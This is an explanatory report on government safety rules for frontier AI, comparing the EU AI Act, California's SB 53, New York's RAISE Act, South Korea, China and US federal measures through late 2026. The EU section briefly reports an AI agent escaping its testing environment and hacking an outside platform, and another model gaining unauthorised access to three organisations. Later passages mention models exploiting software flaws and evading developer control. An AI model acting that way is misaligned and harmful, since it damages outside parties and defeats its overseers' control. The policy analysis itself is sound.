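# Government safety standards for frontier AI: why most countries have none, and how to set risk classes and halting thresholds

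## What would a government safety standard for frontier AI consist of?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and those close behind them. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse data and carry out long jobs on a computer, whereas most earlier AI systems did one task. A government safety standard would be a legally binding document that sets out what developers (the companies and other bodies that train frontier models) must do to keep their models from causing serious harm.

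Most existing and proposed rules aim to prevent three harms. A model might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, above all a biological one, by supplying expertise the person lacks. It might find and exploit flaws in software, which would make attacks on power grids, hospitals or banks cheaper and more frequent. And people might lose control of a model, so that it acts against their wishes and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, found that developers' own safety policies mostly address the same harms.

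Definitions of frontier AI have had to change as models improve. In October 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* defined frontier AI by comparison with "today's most advanced models". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses a later version that drops "today's" so that the definition stays current. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is more exact, and counts a model or system as frontier if its scores across many tests of general ability are at most a year behind the best available. But any definition based on general ability can miss a specialised model, such as one trained on biological data, that could be dangerous in its own field and still score poorly on general tests.

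### Where in development a rule could apply

Developers build a model in stages, and a rule can apply at any of them. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text and other data, from which it learns general patterns. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Before the training run starts, nobody knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do, but the developer knows how large the run will be. A rule can therefore require the developer to give notice, submit a safety plan or get permission before starting.

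After pretraining, developers make the raw model useful by training it further on selected examples and rewarding it for good answers. Recent gains in ability have come increasingly from this stage, called post-training, and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, so a check made only at the end of pretraining would miss much of what the finished model can do.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff use the model before its public release, or without one. Rules that start at public release don't cover this stage. The UK government warned in 2023 that merely developing a high-risk system could lead to harm if the model leaked, was stolen, or caused damage while in use inside the company.

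A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download, after which it cannot take the model back.

In practice, the stages overlap. Developers alternate between training and testing, and they keep updating models after release. A rule that applies "before deployment" therefore has to define deployment and specify whether an update, or a new tool such as web access, requires a new assessment.

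### Laws, standards and promises

People often use the names for different kinds of rules loosely, but the differences matter here because only some of these documents bind developers.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Does it bind developers? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature | Yes | The EU AI Act; California's SB 53 |
| Regulation | A government agency, under powers a law gives it | Yes | US rules on dangerous microbes |
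| Technical standard | A recognised standards body, by consensus | Only if a law or regulator makes it compulsory | International quality and safety standards |
| Code of practice | Officials, experts and companies together | Usually not, but following it can help to show compliance | The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often at a government's invitation | No | The pledges 16 developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 |
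| Safety framework | The developer itself | Not by itself, though a law may require one | Company policies on dangerous capabilities |

(European usage adds a complication: an EU "regulation" is itself a law that applies directly in every member state, and the AI Act is one.)

The International Trade Centre's *International standards* describes a technical standard as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus for common and repeated use. A standard is normally voluntary and becomes compulsory only when a regulator refers to it. World trade law also distinguishes voluntary standards from mandatory "technical regulations", according to the American National Standards Institute's *Standards Alliance Handbook 2022*.

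The European Union has an established procedure for giving a standard legal effect without making it compulsory. The law sets the results that companies must achieve and, as the European Commission explains in *Scope and objectives*, leaves the technical detail to standards and codes of practice. The Commission, the EU's executive, asks the standards bodies for a text and names the legal provisions it should support. A technical committee drafts the standard, with an annex that matches its requirements to those provisions, and independent consultants check the match. The Commission then cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) stresses that the legal effect comes from this citation, not from the standard itself. A company that follows a cited standard gains a "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators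 initially assume it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. The company must still obey the law, but the burden of evidence shifts in its favour.

Until a harmonised standard exists, Article 55 of the EU AI Act lets developers of the most powerful general-purpose models rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard has to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice meets the relevant articles of the Act, as the civil-society project CADE reported in *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code remains non-binding. Under another article of the Act, the Commission could also formally approve the code and give it "general validity" across the Union.

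A government-authorised standard is a written safety requirement that a public authority has issued or formally endorsed, so that meeting it has legal effect. Publication by a government does not by itself give a document that effect. The UK's 2023 paper describes thresholds set in advance, safeguards tied to each one and preparations for a pause, which are much of what a standard would contain. But the government said the paper should not be read as policy "that must be enacted", and a developer that ignored it broke no rule.

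Company safety frameworks are often more detailed, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that new laws increasingly require developers to have one. This gives the framework some legal weight, but it doesn't make the thresholds official if the law lets the developer choose them.

### The four parts, in a microbiology laboratory

Besides legal force, the standard has to specify which models it covers, what developers or inspectors measure, what level is acceptable, and what must happen when a model exceeds that level. A limit has no effect if nothing has to happen when a model exceeds it. Two inspectors can also disagree about whether the same model complies if the standard doesn't specify what to measure.

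American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes contain all four parts. They define coverage with a list. The federal regulation *Select Agents and Toxins*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists 36 agents and toxins that threaten human health, among them Ebola virus, smallpox and ricin, and eight more that threaten both people and animals. With some exemptions, no one may possess, use or transfer them without a certificate of registration. The rules also set quantity thresholds for certain toxins, so a researcher who holds no more than 1 milligram of botulinum toxin, or 1,000 milligrams of ricin, generally falls outside them.

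The laboratory's staff assess the risk of the planned work. *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, divides this assessment into the hazards of the biological agent, the activities that could expose someone to it, the likelihood that exposure would cause infection, and the probable consequences.

The result points to one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for agents not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults, and it needs no special equipment. Level 2 covers moderate risks and adds safeguards such as eyewash stations and self-closing doors. At level 3, for agents that can spread through the air and kill, researchers work in protective cabinets and the building draws air inward from the corridors. Level 4 is for agents with a high risk of airborne infection and life-threatening disease for which no vaccine or treatment exists.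 Staff wear full-body suits with their own air supply or handle the agent only inside sealed cabinets. Each level is a risk class, meaning a category with required safeguards. Several AI developers have borrowed the idea.

The regulation's section on *Biosafety* (eCFR) requires containment procedures "sufficient to contain" the agent, without giving a number for the acceptable level of risk. The technical detail is in a separate manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes with the National Institutes of Health. The two agencies call it an "advisory document" and stress that they did not intend it as regulation. Yet under the regulation, laboratories should consider the manual when they write their compulsory biosafety plans. This gives the advisory text legal weight, though less than a European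 standard gains from citation in the Official Journal.

The government can also suspend a laboratory's registration if it fails to meet the requirements. The laboratory must then immediately stop all use of the agents the order covers and secure them against theft or release. In July 2019 the CDC suspended the registration of the US Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The institute's steam plant for sterilising waste had failed the year before, and the chemical system that replaced it caused new problems. The CDC told Army Times that the suspension would last until the institute had corrected its deficiencies (*The CDC shut down an Army lab*, 2019). In November 2019 the CDC partly lifted the suspension, but the CDC and Army leaders had to approve each set of studies. The CDC fully restored the registration on 27 March 2020, after a site visit, according to the U.S.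 Army (2020).

So this halt had a trigger, a condition for ending it and a supervised halfway stage. But it covered only what was on the list, and the institute's work on the new coronavirus continued throughout because that virus was not listed.

The comparison with AI is limited because scientists usually know a good deal about a microbe before a laboratory orders a sample, whereas a developer learns what a new model can do mainly by training and then testing it. Further training can also change the model's capabilities.

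### Four kinds of threshold

Most proposals for frontier AI rely on thresholds, values above which extra duties apply. Thresholds are the standard way to decide whom a rule covers, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, and they are always a compromise between what a government cares about and what anyone can measure.

A **compute threshold** is a cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or ten trillion trillion. The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can calculate the figure before training starts. However, training compute is a poor measure of what a model can do, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated as better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation.

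A **capability threshold** is a limit on what the model can do. A typical one is the ability to give a novice substantial help in building a biological weapon. Testers can check for this ability directly, but their results don't cover many other factors that affect the danger, such as how many people want to misuse the model and whether its safeguards would stop them.

A **risk threshold** sets a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest capping the percentage-point increase in the likelihood that criminals use the system to cause a given amount of economic damage. They consider risk thresholds the most principled kind, but in 2024 judged them too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. They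 advised using compute as a first filter, capability as the main trigger for safeguards, and risk thresholds to help set the capability limits.

A **halting threshold** is a condition that, once met, requires training, internal use or release to stop until stated conditions are satisfied. It is defined by this consequence, so it can use any of the other measures. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if a model reached the "Critical" capability level, the company would halt further development until its safeguards met a matching standard. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead proposes a pause at a set amount of training compute, on the ground that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot catch failures nobody has thought of.

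It also matters which risk a threshold refers to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates residual risk, which remains once safeguards are in place, from marginal risk, which is the change in risk a model causes relative to a baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain disaster is 1 per cent with existing tools and 1.1 per cent once a new model is released. The marginal risk is a tenth of a percentage point, which may sound tolerable. But if the next developer uses 1.1 per cent as its baseline, and the one after that uses 1.2 per cent, every release can pass the same test while the total risk keeps rising.

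## Which governments have binding safety rules for frontier AI?

Most countries have no binding safety rule aimed at frontier models. In early December 2026, 28 of the 193 UN members had one in force: the 27 EU countries, which share a single law, and South Korea. The US federal government has no such law and has relied on executive orders, testing agreements and export controls. California has had its own law since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

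Twenty-nine countries have binding safety rules for frontier AI, if California's rules are enough to count the United States. China is the thirtieth if the count includes rules that cover every public chatbot and image generator without singling out the most capable models. No country has a binding rule that states how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

The number of countries with binding rules is also an awkward measure of how much of the industry those rules cover. Most EU members have no frontier developer of their own, but the EU's AI Act matters to the industry because it also covers foreign companies that supply the European market (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). California is only one state, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there.

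*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed the preparedness of 24 countries, using public information up to the end of August 2026. It covered institutions, standards and international cooperation as well as law. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how models are deployed, or for reporting incidents and near misses.

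### The European Union

The AI Act has two layers of duties for general-purpose models. The basic layer requires technical documentation and a copyright policy. It starts at 10²³ operations of training compute, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals. The second layer is for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed about 18 models above 10²⁵ operations.

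Developers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack. The Act says little about how to do this and leaves the details to the voluntary Code of Practice.

The Code covers more kinds of harm than any American law. Besides weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, developers must consider large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. They must bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they cannot find suitable experts. Industry objected that this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

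The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. According to CSIS, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The developer also sets the thresholds and sorts risks into tiers, including the tiers it considers acceptable. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office therefore enforces rules whose definitions it has little power over. Developers decide what "safe" means, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose that these are their own decisions. She proposes a public list of these choices that would not dictate what they should be.

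But the Commission doesn't have to accept a developer's judgement. The duties applied from August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrective measures. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that these evaluations can take place before release. The Office can also withdraw a model from the EU market, according to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm that cites Politico. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. None of these powers expressly lets the Office stop a training run, and nobody has tested whether a "corrective measure" could do so.

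The EU has delayed a different part of the AI Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems. This category is based mainly on what a system is used for, such as recruitment. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). When the package was still a proposal, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay did not directly affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models.

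The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties.

Two incidents that summer have become the first hard cases. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out long computer tasks by itself, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

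OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the incidents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Euronews first reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents at all. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

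Europe has strong legal powers, but it has barely used them and has few staff to enforce the rules. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In a study described by Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### California, New York and Illinois

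Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted at the time. (CSIS gives January 2027, which is the starting date of the New York law.)

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. Every developer of these models must publish a short report with each new release and report critical safety incidents, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Stricter requirements apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

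According to Epoch AI's figures from May 2026, only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 had passed 10²⁶ operations. CSIS concluded that in practice the law would cover only xAI and OpenAI. These are outside estimates, and developers' own figures may differ. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

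The law defines catastrophic risk in some detail. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
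- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The figure of 50 people defines which disasters SB 53 covers, but the law contains no number for how likely such a disaster can be before a developer has to hold a model back.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, and how it uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. It must also cover risks from internal use of the developer's models. The developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

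Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Someone must have died or been injured, a catastrophic risk must have become real, or a model must have deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's servers, hurt nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage would usually not qualify.

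California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation and allows only the state's Attorney General to sue. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine in Europe would be $300 million.

Enforcement also depends on detecting violations. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their own frameworks. The group expected enforcement to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53's whistleblower protections help somewhat.

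In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a review of SB 53 a year after its passage. It found that risks people had treated as hypothetical in 2025 were now documented. Models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and had gained unauthorised access to external databases. The review describes SB 53 as a "critical first step" whose main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see good reason to let companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own risk management, provided that public bodies can check the results.

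Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs better capacity to evaluate models, fuller reports of serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building more capable AI systems. Basic choices about which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks must be still need attention. The review is a guide for officials, not an audit, so it doesn't establish whether developers have complied or whether the law has reduced any risk. Some of the writers have since taken jobs with a stake in the matter, one at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.

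New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a more demanding bill and ended up close to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster finds in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

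The remaining differences mostly make New York's law stricter. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, can write further rules and will charge large developers for its costs. However, the final text has no whistleblower protections, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

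From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It includes no safety evidence, so the requirement is not a safety licence. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

Illinois has approved a similar law, SB 315, that requires outside evaluation. Legislators in California and New York included the same requirement in earlier drafts but removed it, in New York after fierce opposition.

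### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It is a general AI law that also promotes the industry, and only a small part of it concerns frontier models. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares eight jurisdictions, describes the act as a comprehensive statute combined with development policy.

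The frontier duties apply to systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations and that meet further criteria. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to accidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The fine is too small to matter much to a large developer, so the law's force depends mostly on the ministry's orders and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with it.

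China regulates much earlier in a product's life than California does, but with a different aim. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, in practice before launch. The measures don't cover research or internal use as long as the public in China has no access, so a developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally without triggering them.

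The accompanying national standard sets out how providers should test their models. It lists 31 risks, most of them about content: threats to state power, discrimination, commercial misconduct, and breaches of privacy and other rights. Providers draw a sample of the model's answers, and at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. Western frontier rules lack an official pass mark of this kind. But the mark measures the acceptability of a chatbot's answers, so a model could pass easily and still be able to help someone build a weapon.

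China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, discusses loss of control over AI and its misuse for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance and does not require developers to meet any threshold.

### Britain, Japan and India

Britain has no binding rule aimed at frontier models. It leaves AI to the regulators of each sector, as Prabhakar and colleagues describe, so the medical regulator deals with medical AI and the financial regulator with financial AI. The government also runs the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The institute has technical expertise that many regulators lack, but it works with developers by agreement and cannot forbid a release.

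Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and has no penalties for private companies. India relies on its data protection law and a governance structure that is still being developed. General laws on fraud, product safety and privacy still apply to AI companies in all three countries, but mostly after something has gone wrong.

### Who sets the limit

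The table compares the rules on the points that matter most for a safety standard.

| Rule | Trigger | Required tests | Who judges whether the risk is acceptable | Power to block release | Power to stop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the AI Office | Model evaluation and risk assessment; outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | The developer first, but the Commission can disagree | Yes, including withdrawal from the market | No express power |
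| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; main duties also need revenue above $500 million | Risk assessments under the developer's own framework | The developer | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | The developer | No, though a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file | No, with the same filing condition |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ operations and further criteria | Risk assessment throughout the system's life | The developer, which reports to the ministry | No approval stage; the ministry can order a violation to stop | No express power |
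| China's generative AI rules | Public services that could influence opinion | Security assessment, mostly of content | The regulator, using a national standard | Yes | No |
| Britain, Japan, India | None | None specific to frontier models | The developer | No power specific to frontier models | No |

Except in China, every binding rule covered here leaves the first judgement about acceptable risk to the developer. SB 53, for example, requires a company's framework to describe the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer". If a company's framework promised to withhold any model that could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and the company released such a model anyway, the Attorney General could seek a fine of up to $1 million. But the company could change the promise before the release without anyone's permission, provided it published the new framework and a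 justification within 30 days of the change. The law has some value because it obliges companies to be open and to keep their current promises, but it sets no minimum for what they promise.

CSIS found that this approach has spread because the stricter alternatives failed. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains the requirement. The laws that passed mirror what leading companies were already doing. The same few developers, researchers and campaign groups took part in the debates on both sides of the Atlantic, which helps explain why the rules are similar. CSIS says this overlap could provide a blueprint for a federal law, but describes the shared measures as the minimum that everyone involved could accept.

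## What has the US federal government done instead of setting a standard?

The federal government first tried to supervise frontier developers by requiring them to report to it. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order, which directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress. The order used a 1950 law on defence production to require developers to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure that California later chose for SB 53. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights and the results of their safety tests. But the order set no limit on how dangerous a model could be, so a developer could report an alarming test result and still release the model.

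President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. In its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House still counts the repeal among its achievements, calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful", and lists a 2025 plan to remove "onerous regulations". It also announced an order under which the government would start examining frontier models before their release.

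### Testing by agreement

The Biden-era AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, survived but was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It tests models for dangerous capabilities by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the institute in 2024, and in May 2026 CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. They provide for evaluating models before public release.

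These agreements give the government early information about a model, but CAISI cannot forbid a release, whatever it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute also lacks that power. Microsoft signed a parallel but broader agreement with the British institute on the same day.

By then, officials were worried mainly about hacking. NHS England, which runs the English health service, was closing off hundreds of public code repositories that month and cited Anthropic's Mythos model. The White House was drafting an order on vetting AI models.

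### Thirty days' early access

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* sets out the steps. The national security agencies first build a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. They then design a procedure for developers to ask whether an unreleased model falls under the framework.

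The NYU Stern Center considers the benchmark the most valuable part of the order because it could show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The center also thinks it is a more reliable basis for reviewing models than Biden's order provided. That view is reasonable because the benchmark tests capability directly, while Biden's order relied on a compute threshold. But the benchmark covers only hacking, not biological weapons or loss of control.

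The legal website Just Security objected that key elements of the process were undefined. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The groups praised the administration's efforts on AI but objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

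Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend, since a published test of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well (or badly) on it. That reasoning doesn't obviously justify withholding the score at which a model falls under the framework, which official decides, or how long the decision may take. Conner lists other open questions: which models the framework covers, who may see the text, and whether a developer in the scheme may still share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters for Microsoft because it has an agreement with the British institute.

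### Two models withdrawn, one held back

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order and without any framework in place, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on 1 July, according to Conner.

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including some who are in the United States. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of the model Claude Mythos 5. Americans lost access to Fable too, presumably because a company selling access over the internet cannot easily verify every customer's nationality.

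The journalist Lee (2026) writes in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the big question after 12 June was whether the government had singled out Anthropic or had begun to treat the whole industry this way. There was reason to think it had singled out Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published the day after the withdrawal, raised the suspicion that officials were not very frightened of the model itself. The administration had feuded with Anthropic for almost a year over the safeguards the company wanted on military use of Claude, and had called it a supply chain risk.

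Lee considered the question settled two weeks later, when OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. The geopolitical analysts Stratfor reported that OpenAI objected to making such vetting the "long-term default" but thought cooperation was the best way to get wider access later. The same day, Anthropic said the Commerce Department had cleared it to release Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations.

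The OpenAI case doesn't rule out a grudge against Anthropic, but it shows that the government was willing to restrict another company's model too.

### Is this a licensing system?

The US government says it has not created a licensing system, in which a company needs official permission before it can sell its product. Section 3(c) of the June order provides that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for developing or releasing AI models. The NYU Stern Center reads this as a rejection of an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before they go on sale. That idea had been circulating in Washington for weeks.

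Critics answer that developers now need permission anyway. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, pointed to Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof that the order established an involuntary preapproval regime. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Their argument holds whatever the order's wording, because a developer that skips the voluntary review risks losing its best product just after launch, when customers have started to rely on it. Asking first is less risky, and once every developer does so, the government's answer works as a licence.

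Both sides are right, but about different legal powers. The disclaimer in section 3(c) limits only what the order authorises. The Commerce Department's power over exports comes from separate laws, which do allow it to require licences. Reddy writes that the government used the voluntary system to shape the release of two models in June, but the framework was reportedly not finished until August. The government seems to have relied instead on export law in Anthropic's case and on pressure in OpenAI's.

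In June 2026, a developer could not look up in advance what level of capability would lead to a restriction or what safeguards would end it. At Fort Detrick, by contrast, the Army could consult published rules and had a set of deficiencies to correct. Transformer called the arrangement the worst version of licensing, "an arbitrary, post-hoc system without any rhyme or reason". It also noted that Anthropic itself supports letting the government block unsafe releases, though not in this way. Axios's newsletter *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

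Both opponents and supporters of regulation have raised objections. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions from it. The first concessions might serve the public, but later ones could restrict speech, and the institute compares the result to the Chinese government's veto over AI products. Stratfor is concerned that limits on release and export may slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad.

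Published criteria would partly address the James Madison Institute's objection, because a company could cite them when an official demanded something else. They would not address Stratfor's objection, because a clear rule can delay a release for as long as an arbitrary one.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In late September the administration tried a different approach. On 29 September 2026, after a meeting at the White House, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. On the same day he ordered federal agencies to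 use it in place of "artificial intelligence".)

The text fills one page, with a second for the signatures. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not break into other computer systems.
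2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. According to the accord, turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

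Some accounts call the accord by another name. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and never mentions an accord. The two are almost certainly the same document, because they came out of the same meeting, have the same six companies and four points, and share phrases, including "robust internal controls" and a line about models that "hack or access technical systems".

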